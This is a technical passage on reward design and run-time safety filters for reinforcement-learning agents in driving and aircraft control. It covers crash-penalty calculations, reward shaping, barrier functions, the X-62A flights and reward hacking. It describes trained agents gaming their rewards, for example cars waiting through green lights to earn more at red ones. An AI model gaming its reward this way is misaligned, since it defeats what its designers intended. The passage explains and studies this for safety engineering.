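To measure this tolerance, Knox and colleagues calculated each function's *indifference point*, the accident rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 before a parked car would outscore it. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Another, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for a successful crossing and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten crossings made up for one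 collision, ignoring a small penalty per time step.

Practice does not seem to have changed much. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) sorted the reward terms in about 100 papers. Roughly 70 papers have a collision penalty, 60 have a term for speed, 40 have a term for staying near the lane centre or planned path, and 30 have a term for pointing the right way. Only about 25 reward the car for reaching its goal. These counts show that shaping is still common, but they cannot show whether crash penalties have become more realistic, because some of the papers are older than the 2021 review and Delavari and colleagues did not calculate indifference points.

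### The indifference point of a 10 km trip

Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed at the indifference point. The other trips end in a crash halfway. Then

$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

where each $G$ is the undiscounted return of that kind of trip. Knox and colleagues convert $p$ into a distance per crash:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

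The fraction is the number of successful trips for every crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash.

Suppose the car from the first section earns 10 points per kilometre on its 10 km trip and loses 150 for a crash. A successful trip scores 100, a trip with a crash scores 50 − 150 = −100, and parking scores 0. The average trip scores the same as parking when half of the trips succeed, so $p$ is 0.5 and the indifference point is (1 + 0.5) × 10 = 15 km per crash. Any car that averages more than 15 km between crashes outscores a parked one.

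In this example, the car earns points only for distance, so it earns nothing when parked, and the indifference point is simply the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre.

| Crash penalty | Indifference point |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 km per crash (every trip ends in a crash) |
| 150 | 15 km |
| 10,000 | 1,000 km |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 km |
| 8,000,000 | 800,000 km |

With a penalty below 50, the car scores above zero even if it crashes on every trip, so the reward also fails the order check. To require at least 800,000 km per crash, the designers need a penalty of 8 million points, about 53,000 times the original 150.

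The other reward terms also affect this calculation. If the car also loses 1 point per minute and the trip takes 20 minutes, it earns a net 8 points per kilometre instead of 10. The same 8 million point penalty then corresponds to a million kilometres per crash.

Designers can judge whether such a number is reasonable by converting it into money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for all terms of the reward. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger, a point is worth 10 cents and the penalty is $800,000 per crash. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Since most crashes kill nobody, an average of $800,000 does not seem absurdly high or low.

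### Learning under a very large crash penalty

A penalty of 8 million may be right for the finished policy, but it makes learning very hard. A half-trained car that crashes once per 1,000 km, or on one trip in a hundred, scores an average of 100 − 80,000 = −79,900 points per trip. Parking scores 0, so the agent learns to stay parked and gets no more practice. The much smaller penalties derived earlier for deterministic simulators don't help, because they assume a safe policy never crashes.

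Training software can also shrink the penalty without the designers noticing. Some programs clip rewards to a fixed range to keep learning stable. Knox gives the example of a reward function that assigns −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes no larger than the reward for reaching the goal.

One remedy is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one trained to imitate human drivers. Another, which Knox and colleagues propose, is to increase the crash penalty during training. A car that crashes once per 1,000 km outscores a parked one as long as the penalty is below 10,000, so the designers might start at 5,000. Once the car reaches 10,000 km per crash, they can raise the penalty to 50,000, and so on up to 8 million. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, which grows because the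 agent is breaking a limit, this penalty grows because the agent has improved. The lower penalties are a temporary form of shaping, and by the end the agent trains on the true reward.

Towards the end of this schedule, crashes become too rare to learn from, as described in the section on thresholds. At 800,000 km per crash, the car crashes on only one trip in 80,000. The designers then need to either make dangerous scenes more common in the simulator and adjust the crash penalty for their frequency, or add a constraint on close approaches.

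### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers who want to give the agent hints can do so without changing the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced *potential-based shaping*. The designers choose a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives every state a number, with higher numbers for more promising states. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

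$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

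For the 10 km trip without discounting, the potential could be the car's distance along the route in kilometres. The car gains 1 point for each kilometre forwards and loses 1 for each kilometre backwards, so driving in circles earns nothing. The potential resets to zero when the trip ends, so the car loses 10 points if it arrives and 5 if it crashes halfway. If a team forgets this reset, the crashed car keeps 5 extra points, and the shaping becomes an ordinary reward for progress.

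Potential-based shaping can also fix a lane-keeping term. An ordinary penalty for distance from the lane centre accumulates at every step, so a car that pulls out to pass a parked van is penalised throughout the manoeuvre. If the designers use the negative of that distance as the potential, the car loses reward as it pulls out and regains it as it returns.

Knox points out that the guarantee assumes the agent stores a separate value for each state and that every episode eventually ends, which designers often overlook. A neural network violates the first assumption, so shaping may still change what it learns. He also mentions a proof that this kind of shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of how good its actions are. That explains why shaping can speed up learning without affecting the optimum, since the agent learns faster from good initial estimates and eventually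 corrects bad ones through experience.

Whatever method they use, designers should keep the shaping in a separate function and plot the true return next to the shaped one. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards at the expense of the task. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for refining driving policies, also uses two separate rewards. One scores progress and rule violations for many simulated futures, and the other is a sparse safety signal that corrects the first. The safety signal penalises a car for moving too slowly only when the path ahead is clear, so it does not penalise waiting for a pedestrian.

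### What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, found that 92% had done the same, and then tested how this practice affects the reward.

Their test task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true measure of success is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

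Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how often the agents were fed during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. With one function, agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and for about 6 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect, and one function led to about 28 fed steps per episode with one algorithm but about 3 with another.

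They also gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Most were doctoral students, and some counted as experts because they had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted a function whose best policy solved the task. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 (53%) had specified a different task from the one they intended.

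The usual cause was scoring each state by how good it seemed and ignoring how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Although this ranking looks sensible, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step. Five in six participants judged states one by one like this, while only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

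Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants, or 68%, overfitted their reward to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is less convincing than the 53%. They counted a participant if any earlier function beat the final one by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the participant had chosen a different one. The margin works out at only 4 fed steps per episode, out of 200. Some gaps were much larger, however. One participant discarded a function that led to about 28 fed steps with one of these algorithms and submitted one that led to 0.2.

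Knox and colleagues accept adjustments to a separate shaping function, and to the reward itself when the agent's behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong outcome. Language models now write and revise reward code automatically. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) refines such code using diagnostics from training, and compares the process to writing, testing and debugging a program. An automated loop can try many more functions than a person, so it can also overfit more thoroughly. Its designers should therefore test the final function with an algorithm that the loop never used.

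### One positive reward and early termination

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tried the opposite of piling up reward terms. Their agent earns reward only for completing its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t \;-\; T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each $p_t$ is a multiplier for a soft constraint, such as the speed limit or comfort. It is 1 while the car complies and between 0 and 1 while it doesn't. A serious violation, such as a collision, ends the episode. $T$ is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

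A car that completes the whole route without violations scores 100. If it speeds for 10% of the route and the multiplier for speeding is 0.5, that part earns half its points and the car scores 95. Each part of the route counts only once, so the car cannot earn back the lost points or gain extra points by driving in circles.

The formula also ranks violations without any tuned weights. Suppose the car can still earn $R$ points on the rest of the route. It loses $R + 1$ points if it collides, but at most $R$ if it breaks soft rules for the rest of the trip. If the only way to avoid a certain collision is to cross a line, crossing always scores higher. Ending the episode works as a deterrent here because the remaining rewards are positive. In the first section, the car lost a point per second, so ending the episode early improved its score.

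Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction calculated by hand-written rules. Some agents trained with it learned to wait at green lights. A car stopped at a red light received the full speed reward, and lights in the simulator are red most of the time, so these agents waited through the short green phase and collected more reward at the next red.

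They trained both versions with the same algorithm in CARLA and measured the *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every violation.

| Reward | Driving score, batch size 256 | Driving score, batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion only | 21 | 38 |

At the larger batch size, agents with the Roach reward stayed still on many routes because a stationary car still earned points for position and direction. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help an agent move past this behavior. The difference between the best results, 38 and 34, is smaller than the variation between training runs with the Roach reward. The simple reward's advantage is that it still works at large batch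 sizes, which let many simulators run in parallel.

They used that advantage to train on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, which raised the driving score from 31 to 64. On the same test, Roach with its original settings scored 22 and the best agent trained by imitation scored 62. A rule-based driver scored 73, but it had advance information about which dangerous situation was coming. All of these agents received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, and CaRL trained in the same simulated towns where it was tested.

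Using a single reward term had limits in a second simulator, nuPlan. Each run there lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, so the agent needed a small bonus per step to keep driving safely afterwards. The researchers also replaced the multipliers for time to collision, speed and comfort with terms added to route completion, using the same weights as nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training data. Together, these changes raised the agent's score by about 2.5 points, to 93 or 94 out of 100. They advise against this reward in general because a similar one led to worse driving in CARLA.

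CaRL's reward fails the order check because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. On a 10 km trip, the car earns 10 points per kilometre, as in the example above, but the crash penalty is 1 instead of 8 million. The driving score has the same flaw, since a trip with a collision still scores more than no trip. A collision also loses the car fewer points the closer it is to its destination: 91 when it has covered 10% of the route, but only 11 at 90%. Ending the episode at a collision therefore deters an agent from a certain crash, but a small risk of one reduces its expected reward very little.

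Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept $T$ small so that an untrained agent would not learn to avoid driving. Designers could train with the original reward first and then raise $T$ step by step, as with the growing penalty. They should also add a time penalty, because only the discount factor favors arriving sooner. Without discounting, a three-hour trip scores as much as a 20-minute one.

### Penalising risk before the collision

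In nuPlan, CaRL's agent loses part of its progress reward when it comes close to hitting another car, because one of the multipliers depends on the time to collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts a separate penalty for such risks, as part of a reward with several levels. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort about 0.06. The agent loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks a traffic rule. The penalty for a collision ranges from 25 points at a standstill to 50 at top speed, so braking reduces the penalty even when a crash is unavoidable. There is no penalty for running out of time, so the agent has no reason to force its way through traffic.

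The risk penalty depends on the gap between the car and the vehicle or obstacle that poses the greatest danger. For a vehicle straight ahead, leaving out the sideways part of the formula, it is

$$\left[\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{r}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

where $r$ is the desired gap. The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap. Abouelazm and colleagues calculate it twice and average the results, once with a fixed $r$ of 2 m and once with the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which grows with speed. For crossing traffic, the second calculation uses the time to collision instead, and the penalty begins when that falls below 7 seconds.

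Agents trained at intersections without traffic lights were tested at three new ones. The table compares the reward with and without its risk penalty.

| Traffic density | Collisions without / with risk penalty | Left the road without / with | Successful trips without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% / 19.6% | 0.2% / 7.3% | 64.0% / 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% / 30.5% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 45.5% / 60.6% |
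| 1.0 | 62.7% / 38.8% | 0.0% / 12.8% | 36.3% / 48.4% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, but counting trips that left the road erases almost half of that gain. Agents apparently avoided other cars by swerving off the road. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, but a steeper penalty near the road edge might reduce it. The reward may also fail the order check. The car earns up to 1 point per step for progress, so, ignoring risk penalties along the way, a car that crashes after more than 50 steps at top speed can still outscore a parked car.

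Most of the risk penalty is shaping by the standards of Knox and colleagues, since a near miss harms nobody, although it may frighten the passengers. The results suggest that shaping helps when training is limited. Jaeger and colleagues likewise found that the complex reward did better than the simple one at the small batch size. A team with little computing power may need shaping, preferably in the potential-based form, while a team that can train on hundreds of millions of samples should try the simple reward first.

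### Tuning the costs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The designers of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, tuned the penalties in its reward function under regulatory oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The designers described the problem as a Markov decision process and solved it with *dynamic programming*, which calculates the best action for every state from a model instead of learning by trial and error. This produced a large table of values that the system looks up in flight.

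The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Smaller penalties apply to issuing an alert, strengthening it and reversing it from "climb" to "descend", because pilots may stop trusting a system that alerts them needlessly or changes its advice.

The ratio between these penalties plays the same role as the indifference point for the car. If the penalty for a near collision is 100 times the penalty for an alert, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 1 percentage point. If the ratio is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 points, so the system alerts pilots earlier and more often.

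To tune the costs, the designers calculated the table, ran it on many simulated encounters modelled on radar recordings, and counted near collisions and alerts. They compared the results with those of TCAS and looked for advice that pilots would find strange. Then they changed the costs and repeated the process.

This is trial and error, but it avoids the main problem that Booth and colleagues found. Apart from small errors caused by dividing the state into a grid, dynamic programming finds the best policy for the given costs and model, so the designers weren't fitting the costs to the quirks of a learning algorithm. They also judged each version by near collisions and alerts instead of by its total cost. They could still have overfitted the costs to the simulated encounters, so new kinds of air traffic, such as drones, require new simulations and may require new costs.

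## Enforcing limits outside the learned policy

A constraint imposed only in training cannot guarantee the outcome of any single trip. Limits on average cost allow rare violations. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider such violations unacceptable where a failure would be catastrophic. Even with a limit of zero, a neural network may act unsafely in states unlike those it trained on.

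A *run-time filter* checks each action just before the vehicle carries it out. Aerospace engineers usually call this *run-time assurance*. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies the designs by how they handle unsafe actions. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, *replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action, and *projection* changes it to the nearest safe one.

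### Masks and shields

Suppose the car is doing 30 mph, 20 m from a red light, and chooses every half second whether to accelerate, keep its speed, coast or brake. If it keeps its speed, it will be 13.3 m from the line at the next decision but need 14 m to stop, so its state will be irrecoverable. If it coasts and slows at 1 m/s², it will be 13.4 m away and need only 13.0 m to stop. The filter therefore has to forbid keeping speed as well as accelerating, although neither takes the car over the line within the half second.

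A mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ safe}} \pi(a' \mid s)} \;\text{ if } a \text{ is safe, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If the network gives the four actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the car coasts with probability 2/3 and brakes with probability 1/3.

A *shield* is a filter on an agent's actions that software builds from rules written in temporal logic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues turn the rules into an automaton, combine it with a simplified model of the environment, and work out which actions could lead to a violation. In one version, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. For example, if the agent driving a car submits "accelerate, keep speed, coast,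 brake" and the first two are unsafe, the car coasts.

The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so designers can retrain the policy without rebuilding it. In all of the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. However, the method suits only small problems. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, and the computation needed to check actions grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

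### A barrier for the altitude floor

An aircraft's controls are continuous, so a filter cannot check every action one by one. It can compute the range of allowed actions using a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the aircraft is from violating a safety limit. The filter allows only actions that do not shrink this margin too quickly.

The obvious margin is height above the floor, $H - H_{\min}$, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use as the safety function for an F-16. In a dive at angle $\gamma$ and speed $V$, this margin changes at the rate $-V\sin\gamma$. The load $n$, which is what the agent controls, doesn't appear in that rate. Pulling up first changes the dive angle:

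$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -\frac{g}{V}\,(n - \cos\gamma)$$

A filter that looked only at height would therefore act too late. The remedy is to subtract the height the aircraft needs to level out at its load limit $n_{\max}$. With wings level, constant speed and a load that responds at once, the margin becomes

$$h = H - H_{\min} - \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n_{\max} - \cos\gamma}{n_{\max} - 1}$$

Differentiating $h$ and inserting the equation for the dive angle gives

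$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -V\sin\gamma\;\frac{n_{\max} - n}{n_{\max} - \cos\gamma}$$

At full load the margin stays constant, and at any smaller load it shrinks. The barrier condition is $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, where the designers choose $\alpha$. The margin may then shrink by at most a fixed fraction of itself per second, so it never falls below zero. Solving for the load gives

$$n \;\ge\; n_{\max} - \alpha h\,\frac{n_{\max} - \cos\gamma}{V\sin\gamma}$$

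The aircraft from the first section is in a 60-degree dive at 70 m/s, with a 4 g limit and a floor of 1,500 feet. It needs 253 feet to level out and is descending at 199 feet per second. At 1,800 feet its margin is $300 - 253 = 47$ feet. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the minimum load the filter allows is $4 - 47 \times 3.5 / 199 \approx 3.2$ g. If the agent outputs 0.5 g, which would continue the dive in a straight line, the filter executes 3.2 g instead. After a tenth of a second the margin is about 43 feet, whereas the agent's action would have cut it to about 27.

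| Height | Margin $h$ | Agent asks for | Filter executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 247 ft | 0.5 g | 0.5 g |
| 1,900 ft | 147 ft | 0.5 g | 1.4 g |
| 1,800 ft | 47 ft | 0.5 g | 3.2 g |
| 1,753 ft | 0 ft | 0.5 g | 4.0 g |

A larger $\alpha$ lets the agent dive for longer and then forces a sharper pull. With $\alpha$ = 5, the filter would still allow 0.5 g at 1,800 feet. A real filter also needs some spare height because a computer checks the condition only at intervals.

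### Backup controllers

For most vehicles, the margin can't be written as a simple formula. The filter can instead use a *backup controller*, which performs a simple, trusted manoeuvre such as levelling out or stopping. The filter simulates this manoeuvre from the state the aircraft is about to enter. If the simulated manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends somewhere safe, the filter allows the agent's action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. This switching design is called *simplex*.

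F-16s already have a system of this kind. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Switching can be abrupt, so Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest margin along the simulated backup manoeuvre, and $\beta$ sets how early the blending starts. Far from the limit, $\lambda$ is nearly 0 and the agent or pilot flies. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1. When $\lambda$ = 0.5, requests for 0.5 g and 4 g combine to 2.25 g. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft above the floor and inside a boundary on the map.

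### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical guarantees hold only if the model covers everything the real vehicle can do. The example assumes that the load responds at once. If the aircraft took half a second to respond, it would lose about 100 feet in that time, more than the 47-foot margin. The F-16 tests showed a small mismatch of this kind. In the model of Singletary and colleagues, the load never overshoots its command, so capping the command at 4 g should have guaranteed the limit. In flight, the measured load exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g, though they describe the filter as having kept every limit in all tests.

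Accurate sensing matters as much. An altimeter that reads 50 feet too high would also use up the 47-foot margin. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that an autonomous system with a proven filter also needs proven perception, at least within known error bounds. This is hard to achieve for a car that has to find pedestrians in camera images.

There must also be a safe action in the initial state and in every later state the filter allows. At 1,700 feet the example aircraft is already in an irrecoverable state, so the filter works only if it was on before the aircraft got there. In traffic, other drivers can leave a car with no safe action. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers therefore often settle for ensuring that the car is never at fault, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

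*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh et al., 2024) describes a system for the self-driving company Nuro in which one network proposes trajectories and another estimates the risk of each. The agent may choose only among trajectories below a risk threshold. If there are none, a separate recovery policy picks the trajectory with the lowest estimated risk. This is a sensible design, but the risk estimate is learned, so it lacks the kind of guarantee a barrier function has.

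### How an agent comes to depend on a filter

At 1,800 feet, the filter makes the aircraft pull 3.2 g whether the agent commands 0.5 g or 3.2 g, and the reward is the same. An agent trained with the filter on therefore doesn't learn from the reward which command is safe. If someone later switches the filter off, the agent may fly into the ground.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured this with 880 agents in 88 configurations, each trained from ten random starting points. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to come within 20 m of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as it approached. They tested every finished policy 100 times, with the filter on and off. These are the docking results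 for PPO agents with a simplex filter that simulated its backup controller:

| Task | Penalty when the filter steps in | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the corresponding agents succeeded every time with or without the filter. Dependence on the filter also varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a team that trains a single agent cannot infer much from the result.

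Hamilton and colleagues recommend a simplex filter that looks up a precomputed safe set, because agents trained with it succeeded about as often when it was off as when it was on. In 2D docking, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But the paper's appendix shows that with the filter off, these agents flew unsafely, breaking a speed limit on about 155 of an average 230 steps. Agents trained with the same filter and a small penalty broke a limit on only about one step per run and docked 89% of the time.

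The penalty seems to matter more than the filter. Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no filter also broke a limit about once per run, though they docked only 68% of the time. Across all experiments, Hamilton and colleagues rate training with a penalty and no filter as the most effective approach, and recommend a filter with a penalty where training itself has to be safe. In theory, adding the penalty doesn't reduce the reward the agent can earn, since it can always choose the action that the filter would have executed.

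Some agents instead learned from the filter's corrected action as if they had chosen it themselves. When trained using PPO and the precomputed safe set, none of these agents ever docked in two dimensions, with or without the filter. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, and the corrections violate that assumption.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three designs on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in gusts. All filters used the same precomputed safe set. The researchers ran five learning algorithms ten times each, and no filtered agent broke a limit. The table gives the average reward of the final quadrotor policies for three of the algorithms, without a penalty for interventions. Values closer to zero are better.

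| Filter | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement with a backup controller | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |

Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is easy to build. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since a different filter did best with each algorithm. With discrete PPO, the unfiltered agent did slightly better than all the filtered ones and broke no limits in testing. With the other two algorithms, the unfiltered agents had violation rates of 94% and 95%, so almost any filter was an improvement.

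Penalizing interventions usually helped here too. With discrete PPO and a backup controller, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut the share of steps on which the filter intervened from 41% to 1%.

Projection always moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, which tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors can also leave the optimization problem with no solution. Masking is easy with a short list of actions but awkward with continuous ones. The version in this study needs the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it does not work for the aircraft at 1,800 feet, where only loads from 3.2 to 4 g are safe.

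### Whether filtering lowers the achievable reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter can make an agent safer without reducing its performance, contrary to what engineers have long assumed. They define a *perfect filter* as one that leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if it cannot lead to an irrecoverable state.

A perfect filter leaves unchanged every policy that never takes an unsafe action, and it makes every other policy behave like some safe policy. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy, and an ordinary learning algorithm that would find the optimum without a filter will also find the optimum with one. The agent doesn't need any information about the filter, but the same filter has to stay on in operation.

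They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot in two tasks, reaching a goal between pillars and circling inside a wall. One filter simulated a backup manoeuvre at every step and allowed no violations in any of the five training runs per task. The other used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered agent. In the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to higher reward and faster learning, probably because the agent spent less time driving into the wall.

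These conditions were favourable because the obstacles never moved and the robot could always stop, which an aircraft cannot do. A real filter is also rarely perfect, and the theorem does not quantify the loss from an imperfect one. If the designers of the example aircraft allowed for only 3 g in the pull-up, the filter would require 366 feet for levelling out instead of 253, and the agent would lose 113 feet of usable height. An exact calculation of the safe set would avoid this loss, but Oh and colleagues put its practical limit at six state variables, and the F-16 model of Singletary and colleagues has eight.

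*Learning When to Act* (2026) also found that a filter can help. Its agent chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one, with longer waits saving communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its target state. Because the experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, the results don't show which of them helped. The paper suggests that the policy makes use of the safety the filter provides. This dependence is harmless only while the filter is on.

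Designers should therefore record how often the filter overrides the agent. In a variant of the same experiment with a fixed waiting time, the filter overrode the pendulum agent on 80.6% of steps. At that rate the backup controller chooses most of the actions, so the return is a poor measure of the learned policy.

### The X-62A trials

The best-known flights of learned agents were in the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the flights with the Air Force under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA (2023) announced that agents from four teams had flown the aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, agents then flew the first dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023, and the tests continued in 2024.

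The agents learned in simulation. Programme officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this took billions of runs under varying rules of engagement. Several layers outside the policy then kept the flights safe:

- **Safety software.** The team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight software within a day, as Breaking Defense (2024) reports from a DARPA video.
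- **Automatic trips.** The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with allowing the team to update an agent and fly it again within hours.
- **Safety pilots.** The pilots on board could disengage the AI independently. According to Edwards Air Force Base, they never had to do so during the dogfights.

Test planning adds further safeguards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a proposed formation flight with a filtered neural network. It sets a minimum and maximum altitude, requires good visibility and prior simulation of every scenario, and leaves enough room for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft.

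DARPA's main safety result, reported in Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, is that the AI broke none of the training rules that set out safety and ethical norms for airmen. This is a good record for the whole system, but it does not show how much was due to what the agents had learned and how much to the safety software. To judge the policy alone, a designer would need to know how often the software intervened.

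Singletary and colleagues' filter, whose design is public, flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on load, altitude and position. When the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet, the aircraft stayed between them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related barrier filter to supervise a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

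By mid-2026 the tests had moved to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, using a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

The next flights are meant to involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, which will make accurate sensing harder to assume. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A filter against mid-air collisions needs the other aircraft's position, and beyond visual range the safety pilot may have to rely on the same sensors as the agent.

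## Telling misspecification from reward hacking

A run-time filter can stop a car from running a red light, but it won't make the car leave when the light turns green. If a trained car sits through the green phase, its designers have to find out whether they wrote the wrong reward, set the wrong limit or trained the agent badly.

Misspecification is an error in a specification's text or numbers, so it exists before anyone trains an agent. In reward hacking, the agent exploits an error, usually in the specification but sometimes in the simulator, to gain specified reward at the expense of the intended outcome.

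Suppose the car's map lists a limit of 20 mph for a road where the signs say 30, and the car obeys the map. The car takes 112 seconds per kilometre instead of 75, and if the reward function penalizes travel time, the error lowers the car's return. This is misspecification without reward hacking, because the car gains nothing from the error.

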